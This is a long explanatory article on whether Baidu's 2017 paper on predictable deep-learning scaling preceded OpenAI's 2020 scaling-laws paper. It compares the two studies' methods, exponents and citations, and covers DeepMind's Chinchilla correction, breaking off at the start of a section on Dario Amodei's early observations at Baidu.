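# Did Baidu discover neural scaling laws before OpenAI?

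## What was the claim, and how did it spread?

In late 2024, the claim "Scaling Law最早是百度发现的" ("It was Baidu that first discovered the scaling law") spread on Chinese social media. Baidu is the Beijing company that runs China's best-known search engine. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, for how a neural network's error falls as its builders use more training data, a larger network or more computation. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is usually credited with the discovery. Its paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) described such formulas in January 2020. The claim gives priority to an earlier paper by nine Baidu researchers, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), which reported similar regular curves for text, images and speech in December 2017.

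### What a scaling law is

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers on examples until the program's outputs improve. A model's size is its number of parameters, and compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training their language models takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A model ten times as large, trained on the same text, therefore takes about ten times the compute.

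Loss is a model's error score. For a language model, it measures how low a probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gave the next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). If it gave the token a probability of one tenth, the loss is about 2.3. Researchers try to lower the average loss over a large body of text that the model wasn't trained on. In other tasks the error score can be simpler, such as the share of pictures that a model labels wrongly.

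A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b, where b is the exponent. Hestness and colleagues write the error as ε(m) = α·m^β, where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative exponent. They call the plot of error against m a learning curve, and warn in a footnote not to confuse it with the more familiar plot of error against training time. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log ε = log α + β·log m, so the plot of log ε against log m is a straight line with slope β. Most people in the field have this picture in mind. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes loss falling along a power-law curve that appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

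Suppose the exponent is -0.1. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^-0.1, which leaves about 79% of it. Another tenfold increase leaves about 63% of the original, and halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the data. The starting point makes no difference, since α cancels out. Kaplan and colleagues divide by the model's size, so their exponent is positive, but the arithmetic is the same. With their exponent of 0.076 for model size, doubling the parameters leaves about 95% of the loss. The improvements are slow and increasingly expensive, but predictable. A team can train a handful of small models, fit a line to the results, and estimate what a much larger model will achieve before paying for it. Both groups of researchers wrote that the line must flatten at some point.

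"The scaling law" in the Chinese sentence is less specific than any of this. It can mean the general observation that bigger models with more data do better, or a measured power law with an exponent. Weng is mainly concerned with the narrower question of how best to divide limited compute between a larger model and more data. Someone could reasonably give Baidu priority under one of these meanings but not another, and the posts and articles that spread the claim seldom specify which meaning is intended.

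### From November 2024 to the English headline

The claim appeared while the AI industry was arguing about whether scaling had stalled. In November 2024 Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading companies were getting diminishing returns from larger models, and The Information reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, Orion, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of scaling, said the field had hit a wall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall". An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had seen no deviation from scaling laws.

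On 21 November 2024, TIME reported that Baidu researchers had shown in 2017 that more data and computing power brought mathematically predictable improvements in systems for images, speech and language. It added that OpenAI had noticed the same trend and coined the term "scaling laws" in 2020. This account, in a mainstream American magazine, contains nearly all of the Chinese claim, although TIME named neither paper and did not present the matter as a dispute over who was first. It slightly overstates the Baidu result on computing power, because the group's main curves plot error against the amount of training data. The point about the name is fair to the extent that Hestness and colleagues at Baidu wrote of "scaling relationships" in their abstract, while OpenAI's paper used "scaling laws" in its title. Anyone who later searched for the history under its current name would have found the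 OpenAI paper first.

The other support for the claim came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei had worked at Baidu before joining OpenAI, where he co-wrote the 2020 paper with nine others. On Lex Fridman's podcast, in the week before the TIME article, he recalled noticing the pattern in Baidu's speech recognition models as early as 2014. His account was very convenient for anyone who wanted to move the credit from OpenAI to Baidu, because he had helped write the paper with the stronger reputation but placed the beginning of the story at Baidu.

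A search did not find the original Chinese posts, so it is unclear who wrote the sentence first, whether that person had read TIME or heard the podcast, and how many people saw it. The posts probably existed by the turn of the year, because an English report in circulation by early January 2025, "Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?", treated the question as one that recent online discussion had reopened. Sensi Tech Hub's copy of the report was reworded by machine, so it is a usable guide to the argument but a poor one to the original phrasing. The argument was roughly that the United States has the reputation of leading in AI models and most people credit the scaling law to OpenAI's 2020 paper, but one of that paper's authors says he saw something similar at Baidu years before, so China may have been exploring these ideas first.

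In July 2026, a viral article from 新智元, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* ("OpenAI falls from grace! Original scaling law had a bug, a trillion in compute burned for nothing"), claimed that OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws had misled the whole industry. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), which checked the story, confirmed that later researchers had corrected the paper but traced the viral article's most startling figure to a reader's comment under a blog post.

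### Four ways of telling it

The English headline frames the matter as a contest between countries. The Chinese sentence on its own is narrower, since it names a company and doesn't mention China or America. TIME's version is also about companies, and credits one with the finding and the other with the name.

Researchers have been dividing the credit in a similar way without much fuss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a technical paper with no stake in the dispute, begins by crediting Hestness and colleagues "and soon after" Kaplan and colleagues with laying the foundation for the study of scaling laws. Social media therefore didn't uncover the Baidu paper's priority, since at least some specialists already knew the paper and cited it first.

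A third version follows Amodei. It was still circulating two years later, when Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed the day worth about 1.8 trillion dollars. The next morning the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) republished *百度最狠前员工* ("Baidu's fiercest former employee"), a profile by Wang Lu of the investment news service PEdaily. According to the profile, the intuition behind scaling laws came from speech recognition work in a Baidu laboratory, and Amodei then took it to OpenAI, where the 2020 paper gave it an official name. Part of the story's appeal is irony, because Anthropic restricts access to its models from China and has a reputation there for closing accounts. Wang repeats a running joke among Chinese users about what Amodei's year at Baidu must have done to him.

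Wang does not mention Baidu's 2017 paper and relies entirely on what Amodei saw in 2014 and 2015. That changes the claim considerably, because by Wang's own chronology Amodei left Baidu at the end of 2015, two years before Hestness and colleagues published. Whatever he took with him was an observation about speech systems and could not have included their measurements across different tasks. Wang also calls Amodei a core author of the OpenAI paper, but according to its statement of contributions, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". He may well have passed on a hunch from Baidu through that guidance, but that would fall far short of showing that OpenAI's result was the same as Baidu's.

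The last version is about a missed opportunity. Wang remarks that nobody foresaw that an intuition from a Baidu laboratory would one day underpin a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A few months earlier, 成妍菁 (Cheng Yanjing, 2026) had published a longer history of Amodei's time at Baidu on the technology site Leiphone, *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* ("What did Anthropic's founder really go through at 'Baidu'?"). Cheng describes a different missed opportunity. After Geoffrey Hinton's group won a famous image recognition contest in 2012, Baidu tried to buy the small firm that Hinton had set up with two students, one of them Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI. The bidding against Google reached 44 million dollars before Hinton chose Google, citing his back trouble and the long flights to China. Cheng writes that if Hinton had chosen Baidu, it would have taken on future founders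 of both OpenAI and Anthropic at almost the same time.

Cheng's account gives Baidu reasons for regret, but most of them concern hiring, and it doesn't discuss scaling laws. Andrew Ng, the Stanford professor who ran Baidu's AI research, left in March 2017, and within months the company had folded its Silicon Valley laboratory into its self-driving car division and other departments. The scaling paper came out that December. If Cheng's dates are right, Baidu may have a more relevant reason for regret, because it was breaking up the laboratory at about the time its researchers were finishing the work that people now want to credit to the company.

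### A Baidu laboratory in California

The laboratory's location and staff also weaken the national version of the claim. Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab, or SVAIL, was in Sunnyvale, California, some forty miles from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Ng recruited for it with high salaries and senior titles. Cheng says that Adam Coates, one of Ng's former students, went straight from a Stanford doctorate to a director-level post at a reported two million dollars a year. Huxiu also names Bryan Catanzaro and Gregory Diamos, whom Baidu hired away from the American chip company Nvidia. Amodei came from a postdoctoral post at Stanford's medical school, after Diamos happened to see some of Amodei's code and pressed the team to make an offer.

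Diamos is the clearest link between this group and the 2017 paper because he is one of its nine authors, who do not include Amodei. The paper gives their affiliation only as "Baidu Research", with a baidu.com email address for each author and no city.

Cheng describes a contest within Baidu over speech recognition between Ng's California laboratory and an engineering team in Beijing under Jia Lei, which belonged to the search business. The laboratory's system, Deep Speech, did better on public test data than the services of Google, Microsoft's Bing and Apple. But the laboratory lacked recordings from real use, especially the high-quality data that the search business held. Jia's team had that data and solid engineering, and it narrowly won an internal test. Ng still ended up in charge of both teams, and Jia left, but Deep Speech never replaced much of what Baidu actually ran. Parts of Cheng's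 account rely on the memories of people who were there and on company gossip, so the details of who complained about whom are much less certain than the laboratory's location and the names of its staff.

China played a part in the work. A Chinese company paid for the laboratory, its executives had spent most of a year persuading Ng to come, and few firms anywhere were spending on that scale in 2014. It is defensible to say that a Chinese company published first, at least for these two papers, but much harder to defend the claim that China discovered scaling laws before America, because the laboratory was in California and drew heavily on Stanford and Nvidia.

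Baidu itself is not known to have claimed that it discovered scaling laws. Its founder, Robin Li, had an obvious chance to do so at the company's annual conference in November 2026, a week before Anthropic's listing, but by Wang's account he talked about businesses whose spending on AI keeps rising while their revenue does not. The closest thing to a claim of priority from inside Baidu is in the 2017 paper, and it is more careful than the slogan. Hestness and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to chart by experiment how error and model size change with the amount of data "for a broad range of application domains and models". They named earlier researchers who had drawn such curves for single tasks, including Amodei's speech recognition team at Baidu.

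## What did Baidu's 2017 paper measure?

Baidu's 2017 paper measures how error falls as the training set grows, in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. Greg Diamos, a co-author, described the work's origins in a 2024 podcast interview, *Greg Diamos AI ML software pioneer* (Connected Social Media). He said researchers at the lab had noticed a surprisingly simple relation between data, model size and accuracy in their speech system. Diamos had just inherited a group of about forty researchers, and they spent about a year trying to reproduce the relation on other tasks to see whether it was real. They "absolutely could not break it". Diamos was speaking from memory and dated the paper to 2016, so his estimate of a year is rough.

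### How the experiment worked

For each task, Hestness and colleagues started from a recent model with a leading score on a large data set. They shuffled the training set and cut it into samples of increasing size, which they called shards. The smallest might hold 0.1% of the data, followed by 0.2%, 0.4%, and so on, up to a shard between a hundred and a thousand times the size of the smallest. They scored every model on a validation set, made up of examples that none of the models trained on.

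Next they looked for the right model for each shard. On the smallest shard, they trained many smaller versions of the original model, with fewer layers or fewer units in each layer, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For each larger shard, they estimated how much bigger the model should be, trained a range of candidates and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). They generally turned off regularization techniques such as weight decay, because these can reduce how much a model of a given size can learn.

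Each point on the learning curve is the lowest error the team achieved with one shard of the data, using whatever size of network worked best. The curve therefore doesn't follow a single network as it sees more data. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

The translation experiments show why the search for the best network mattered. The team first trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard. Their errors fell and then levelled off as each network ran out of capacity. To fit those curves, the team had to add a constant γ, the error that remains at capacity, giving ε(m) = α·m^β + γ. The exponents were -0.360 and -0.300. With the best network at each shard, the straight part of the curve was longer and its exponent was only about -0.128. Part of the difference in exponents comes from the formula, because subtracting γ makes the remaining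 error fall faster.

### Error against data

Most of the networks were recurrent, which means they process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward information from earlier items. The image networks were convolutional, which means they detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture. The table gives the exponents that Hestness and colleagues reported, and the last column is calculated from them.

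| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Error left after ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | share of tokens wrong | -0.128 | 74% |
| Language model, words | loss | -0.066 | 86% |
| Language model, characters | loss | -0.094 | 81% |
| Image classification | share of first guesses wrong (top-1 error) | -0.309 | 49% |
| Speech recognition | share of characters wrong | about -0.30 | 50% |

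Theorists had mostly predicted much steeper curves, with exponents of -0.5 or -1. At -0.5, ten times as much data would cut the error to 32% of its original value. Baidu's announcement said that real models learn real-world data more slowly than theory suggests. Hestness and colleagues could not explain their exponents and called for more theoretical work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists predicting the exponents in advance as an open direction for research.

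The exponents differ greatly between tasks. Halving the image error takes about nine times as many pictures, while halving the loss of a word model would take about 39,000 times as much text. But the exponents also depend on the measure of error, so they don't cleanly rank the tasks by difficulty. For the same image networks, the exponent was -0.309 for top-1 error, -0.350 for loss and -0.488 for top-5 error, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

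The straight line also covers only part of a learning curve. Hestness and colleagues sketched three regions. In the small data region, the model has seen too little data to do better than guessing. In the image experiments, networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per class performed roughly at chance. In the power-law region, each new example reduces the error by a predictable amount. In the irreducible error region, the curve flattens because some of the remaining error comes from mislabeled examples or from real unpredictability in the data. The team had seen this flattening only in toy problems, never in the four real applications, so including it in the sketch was a well-motivated guess.

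### How fast the model has to grow

The team also fitted power laws relating the size of each shard to the size of the best model the searches found for it. The exponent was about 0.69 for the main word models and 0.573 for the image networks. Because these exponents are below 1, the best model grows more slowly than the data.

If a team with a well-tuned word model collects ten times as much text, the loss falls to 10^-0.0656, or about 86%, of its old value. The best model for the larger data set has 10^0.69, or about 4.9, times as many parameters. If training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, the new run takes about 49 times as much compute as the old one. Combining the two exponents gives a loss proportional to compute to the power of about -0.039. Hestness and colleagues had both exponents but didn't write down or test this formula.

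The size results are less consistent than the error results. A deeper version of the word model had an exponent of 0.78 instead of 0.69. For character models, the exponent was 0.78 or 0.92 depending on the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters during training. The team tried too few sizes of speech model to say much about them.

Three of the nine authors later used these curves for planning. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) projected that bringing word models close to the estimated limit of how predictable English is would take about 100 times the data and 23 times the parameters, or 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters. They estimated that a single pass through that text would take one high-end chip about 84 years, without improving the algorithm or splitting the work. They made this forecast of computing needs a few months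 before OpenAI's paper, but they still started from the data, derived the model size from it, and only then calculated the compute.

### Better networks, same slope

Different architectures trained on the same task gave curves at different heights but with almost the same slope, which Baidu's announcement called the most surprising result. The team compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs, a standard recurrent network at the time, with a different design called a recurrent highway network. According to the main text, all of them had an exponent within about 1% of -0.0656. But the appendix gives -0.066 for the LSTMs and -0.070 for the highway networks, a gap of about 6%, so the agreement was probably looser than the main text suggests. In speech, two quite different systems had exponents of -0.299 and -0.296.

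Changing the optimizer did little to the slope either. For character models, Adam, a popular optimizer, lowered the whole curve by about 5% compared with a simpler method, while the exponent moved only from -0.0936 to -0.0954. At that slope, lowering the loss by 5% has the same effect as using about 1.7 times as much data, whether the data set is small or large. If slopes really are the same, a laboratory can save computing by comparing designs on small data sets and expect the best one to stay ahead on larger ones. Hestness and colleagues warned that the data set must still be large enough to reach the power-law region, and that they had no firm rule for telling when it was.

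The Baidu researchers stated the finding cautiously, writing that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent". Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) have since reported some in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They cite the Baidu paper as a source of the conventional wisdom that architecture doesn't change the exponent. Their best design adds layers partway through training. A standard model needed 1.55 times the compute to match it at 10^20 operations, and the advantage grew with scale.

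The evidence on optimizers is more mixed. Ramani and Jain's *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an exponent of about 0.31 with one advanced optimizer and 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent in a simplified mathematical setting, but leaves open whether the effect carries over to large language models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published language-model results, including one case much closer to Baidu's, in which a better optimizer lowered the curve but left its exponent at about 0.05. All these exponents describe loss against compute or model size, so they don't directly contradict Baidu's measurements of error against data. But the broader rule that people drew from those measurements, that architecture can't change the slope, no longer looks reliable.

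### What the paper left out

None of the networks was a transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all large language models now use. Nobody could tell from the Baidu results alone whether transformers would follow the same kind of line, but it was encouraging that a variety of other networks did.

Hestness and colleagues also did not fit a law for error against compute. They discussed compute at some length and suggested that their curves could help people estimate how much they would need to reach a given accuracy, but they treated it mainly as a practical limit. Their longest runs took six weeks, and the largest models often ran out of memory. They did not ask how to get the lowest error from a fixed amount of compute.

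The translation exponent is less certain than it looks in a table. The team wrote that it "would be approximately -0.128" if one projected the curve forward, because the measured errors bent away from the line on the larger shards. According to a note from Irina Rish's 2022 course on neural scaling laws, this bend arose because the best-fit networks became harder to tune as they grew, whereas the fixed-size curves bent because those networks ran out of capacity.

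Word models also began to drift above the line at 10% of the full data set, and character models at 2%. The team took this as a sign of poor settings, and found that larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. That was reasonable, but it means the team used the line to help decide when to stop tuning, since it kept tuning if a point was above the line but not if it was on it. The retuned word models ended up on the line or slightly above it, which would be expected if the line were real, but also if the team stopped tuning when the models reached it.

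### A narrow claim and a warm reception

Hestness and colleagues based their claim to be first on the breadth of their tests and on having measured model size along with error. They did not claim to have discovered that error follows a power law. Baidu claimed no more than they did in its announcement. The company acknowledged that earlier theory had predicted power laws, did not use the word "first" to describe the findings, and said it hoped they would "spark a broader conversation" about speeding up progress in the field.

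Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, covered the paper in the weekly newsletter *Import AI* on 25 December 2017, so at least one person at OpenAI knew of it within weeks. He described the results as "rules-of-thumb" and as the beginnings of a theory of deep learning. He thought the insight was useful but needed more experimental validation, and he took it as a further sign that compute would become as strategic as data (Clark, 2017).

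In March 2018, Adrian Colyer called Baidu's paper "a really wonderful study with far-reaching implications" on The Morning Paper, his blog about computer science research. He was especially interested in how businesses could use the curves to estimate the return on collecting more data. He first wrote that more data puts a company on an "exponential path of improvement". A reader objected that a power law gives diminishing returns, and Colyer agreed and corrected the sentence.

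That September, Hestness presented the results at an industry conference in San Francisco. The talk's summary, *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)* (2018), also reports that larger models need fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy, so training time stays roughly constant as models grow. This finding is not in the paper.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, called the Baidu power laws "strikingly consistent" but objected that they gave no way to predict the error of a particular model. The Baidu team had to search through models at large scale to find the curve there, which Rosenfeld and colleagues said took a prohibitive amount of computation. They instead proposed a single formula in which error depends on both data and model size. They fitted it on one image data set and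 one text data set, using models with up to a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, and it predicted the errors of the larger runs with an average deviation of under 5%.

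## What did OpenAI add in 2020, and did it credit Baidu?

OpenAI's paper came out in January 2020, about four months after the one by Rosenfeld and colleagues. It covered only language, one of Baidu's four fields, but it added two things the Baidu paper didn't have, a fitted law relating loss to compute and a rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. It cited the Baidu paper in friendly terms near the end.

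### Three laws for transformers

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on text from about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The full dataset had 23 billion tokens, and the smallest sample they took from it had 22 million. The models had from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The researchers left the table out of the count because the results then fell on a cleaner line.

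Each of the three laws describes how the loss L falls when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful:

- Model size: L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076. Ten times the parameters leaves 84% of the loss.
- Data: L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095. Ten times the tokens leaves 80%.
- Compute: L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050. Ten times the compute leaves 89%.

N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants with no deeper meaning, since they change with the way the researchers split text into tokens.

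For the first law, the OpenAI team trained models of many sizes on the full collection until they had almost stopped improving. For the second, they trained a single 36-layer network on smaller and smaller samples, ending each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. Baidu's researchers had been more thorough here, since they looked for the best model size at every amount of data. For the third law, the OpenAI team took the lowest loss that any model had reached for each amount of compute. That gave an exponent of 0.057, which became 0.050 after they corrected for using the same batch size in every run.

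OpenAI reported that the laws held over eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute, six in model size and a little more than two in data. The laws fit the smallest dataset poorly, perhaps because one pass through it took only 40 parameter updates.

The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when the team varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40. The team also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Baidu had used to model words. These did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones.

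### Size and data in one formula

In practice both the model and the data are limited, so Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for model size and data. If the data is unlimited, the second term vanishes and the formula becomes the law for model size. If the model's size is unlimited, the first term vanishes, leaving the law for data.

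With the team's fitted constants, a model with a billion parameters would reach a loss of about 2.32 on unlimited text, 2.37 on 22 billion tokens, and 2.62 on 2.2 billion tokens. Even an infinitely large model could not get below 2.53 on 2.2 billion tokens, so past a certain point, enlarging the model does little good without more data.

Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula of this kind before OpenAI did, in September 2019. They had tested it on a transformer, though with at most 41 million parameters and about 100 million words of text. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier formula was similar to theirs, but said in a footnote that it appeared after they had completed their own work. If so, OpenAI's results were largely in place by the autumn of 2019, still well over a year after Baidu's.

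### A rule for spending compute

The rule for dividing a budget comes from a second formula, in which the loss depends on model size and on S, the number of training steps:

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76

The first term is the loss the model would reach after endless training on fresh text. The second is how much further training could still lower the loss, and it shrinks much faster. Training for ten times as many steps cuts the second term by about 83%, while using ten times as many parameters cuts the first by only 16%.

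With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. A model that is too small soon stops improving, while one that is too large gets too little training, so the best size is somewhere in between. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above the value it would eventually reach, and that the compute saved should go into a larger model. They estimated that this would achieve the same loss as the usual practice of training to within about 2% of that value, with 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute.

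The best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the number of training tokens grows as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 5.4 times as large and is trained on about 1.9 times as much text. The team measured the first exponent as 0.73, while the formula had predicted 0.71.

Nobody could have derived this rule from the Baidu curves, because each point that Hestness and colleagues plotted was the best result after full training. The curves included no losses from partly trained models, so they could not show whether stopping a larger model early would have used less compute.

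| | Baidu, 2017 | OpenAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Translation, language, images, speech | Language |
| Networks | Recurrent and convolutional | Transformers, with LSTMs for comparison |
| What the team varied | Amount of data, with a search for the best model at each amount | Model size, data, training steps, batch size, network shape |
| Size of models | Up to 193 million parameters (speech) | Up to 1.5 billion parameters |
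| Language data | Up to 40% of a billion-word collection | Up to 23 billion tokens, or 16 billion words |
| Fitted laws | Error against data, best model size against data | Loss against size, data and compute, and against pairs of these |
| Main practical use | Estimating what more data would bring, comparing designs cheaply | Choosing model size and training length for a given budget |

OpenAI studied language models in more depth, but Baidu covered more types of data. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language, and that it would be interesting to test them on images, audio and video. Baidu had published curves for image and speech recognition two years earlier, but not for generating images or speech.

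### Eight times the model, how much more data?

The two papers openly disagree about how much more data a larger model needs. Kaplan and colleagues found that the penalty for having too little data depends on N^0.74/D, where N is model size and D is dataset size. To keep the penalty constant while the model grows eightfold, the data must grow by a factor of 8^0.74, or about 5. In Baidu's main word models, the best model size grew as the data to the power 0.69, so the data grows as model size to the power 1/0.69, or about 1.45. The same eightfold increase in model size then corresponds to about 20 times as much data (8^1.45).

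Both papers describe their result as sublinear growth, but Baidu's paper means that the model grows more slowly than the data, and OpenAI's means the reverse. Baidu's exponents for other kinds of models also disagree with OpenAI's result. For a model 8 times larger, they give anything from about 10 times the data, for one set of character models, to about 38 times, for images, so the data always grows faster than the model.

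Much of the disagreement comes from the two groups asking different questions. Hestness and colleagues fixed the amount of data and looked for the model that did best on it. They had mostly switched off the techniques that limit overfitting (memorizing the training examples at the expense of new ones), so a model could easily be too big. Kaplan and colleagues kept one such technique on and stopped each run before overfitting set in. They expected a larger model always to do at least as well as a smaller one under those conditions, so no single model size would be best for a data set. They asked instead how much data a model needs before the shortage stops making a noticeable difference. Each number could be right for its own question, but the networks and the text also differed, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences in the two sets of experiments.

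OpenAI gave a separate rule for a fixed compute budget. Model size should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27, so a model eight times as large should train on only about 2.2 times as much text. This figure mattered most to anyone planning a large model, and it turned out to be much too low.

### DeepMind's correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, re-estimated the best way to split compute between model size and training text. They trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods of estimation. All three showed that model size and training text should grow at nearly the same rate, so a model eight times as large should have about eight times as much text.

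DeepMind then tested the prediction by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on most other tests too.

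Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the learning rate. Training usually works best if the learning rate falls to a low value just as the run ends. OpenAI had used one schedule for all its runs and read off losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made training smaller models on less text look less effective than it could be, and DeepMind concluded that it had contributed to the rule's preference for larger models. Many of OpenAI's models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* summarizes later experiments that point to three causes: how researchers count operations, how long they take to raise the learning rate at the start, and how well they tune the optimizer.

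Later studies have supported the equal split. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind study, notes that other groups have found roughly the same result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the DeepMind study's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever count they used.

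DeepMind's formula for the loss has held up less well than its advice on how to split compute between model size and data. The formula adds a term for size, a term for data and a constant, as does the core of the formula Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2019. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data and found that more flexible methods predicted the losses better but still gave a split close to half and half.

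In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) pointed out that because the formula adds its terms, it treats the benefit of more data as the same for small and large models, and it goes wrong when the model or the dataset is very small. Working at Meta, they fixed this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power, as OpenAI's formula had done. This cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on another group's. Apart from the added constant, the new formula is one that Kaplan and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote and rejected on theoretical grounds. OpenAI's advice on budgets was wrong, but its idea that size and data interact looks better now than it did in 2022.

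### What OpenAI wrote about Baidu

Kaplan and colleagues cite the Baidu paper in their section on related work, together with the 2019 follow-up by three of its authors. They call this work "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature", and then point out the disagreement over how fast data must grow. They openly acknowledge the earlier research and do not claim to have been first.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," OpenAI's 2020 paper, cites the Baidu work but gives it rather little credit. It describes that work as a study of how model size and data size scale together. For the power law between performance and data, which was Baidu's main result, it cites two papers from 2001. The passage does not mention that Baidu had found such curves in four fields.

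At least some people around the project knew the Baidu work well. Jack Clark, who is thanked in the acknowledgements, had covered the 2017 paper in his newsletter. Like Amodei, co-author Rewon Child had a Baidu connection. Child had written a speech recognition paper with Adam Coates and others from Baidu's laboratory, and Hestness and colleagues modeled one of their two speech systems on that work.

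One of the Baidu paper's nine authors probably also joined OpenAI after it was published. The name Heewoo Jun appears on both that paper and OpenAI's next large study of the subject, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, from October 2020. That study extended OpenAI's scaling laws to images, video and mathematics, which brought their range closer to that of Baidu's original work.

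### Why OpenAI's paper became the famous one

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the field had been training larger and larger models as a result of OpenAI's paper. They listed several models from different companies, all trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, also connects the rule for dividing compute with the development of GPT-3.

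The rest is inference. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, four months after the scaling paper, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the study. It gave people a striking example of what scaling could do, and nothing comparable followed Baidu's paper. OpenAI had also measured transformers, which were becoming standard, while most of Baidu's networks were of kinds that language researchers would soon abandon. Companies could also use OpenAI's compute rule directly when deciding how to spend millions of dollars on a training run. The rule was wrong, but that probably did little harm to the paper's reputation, since the correction came two years later and kept OpenAI's framing of the problem.

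The textbook's account of scaling laws begins with OpenAI in early 2020, under the heading "Kaplan Scaling Laws", and moves on to Chinchilla without mentioning Baidu. *Scaling Laws for Educational AI Agents* (2026) does the same and calls OpenAI's work the "discovery of scaling laws". *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calls OpenAI's paper the "foundational work".

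Others use wording that leaves room for predecessors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) credits Kaplan and colleagues with studying power laws systematically "for language models", and *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes what is evidently their paper as extending earlier studies to a larger scale. Schaeffer and colleagues are the most generous to Baidu, naming it first and OpenAI second.

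These few examples can't show which habit is more common, but the narrower statements are easier to defend. Hoffmann and colleagues credited OpenAI with being the first to show that loss falls predictably as models grow across a very wide range of sizes. That is fair about the range, because Rosenfeld and colleagues had varied model size by a factor of about four thousand, and OpenAI varied it by a factor of about two million. Baidu had not fitted loss against model size. Crediting OpenAI with discovering scaling laws in general is much harder to justify, because its own paper cites the Baidu study and two studies from 2001.

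## Who had seen the pattern before 2017?

Dario Amodei noticed a version of the pattern at Baidu in late 2014 but took no careful measurements. He had just moved into AI and was working on speech recognition under Andrew Ng, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* from November 2024. People around him kept saying that the field needed better algorithms. He tried simpler changes, such as adding layers to the group's recurrent networks and giving them more data, which he thought of as separate dials. The models kept improving as he turned the dials up and trained for longer.

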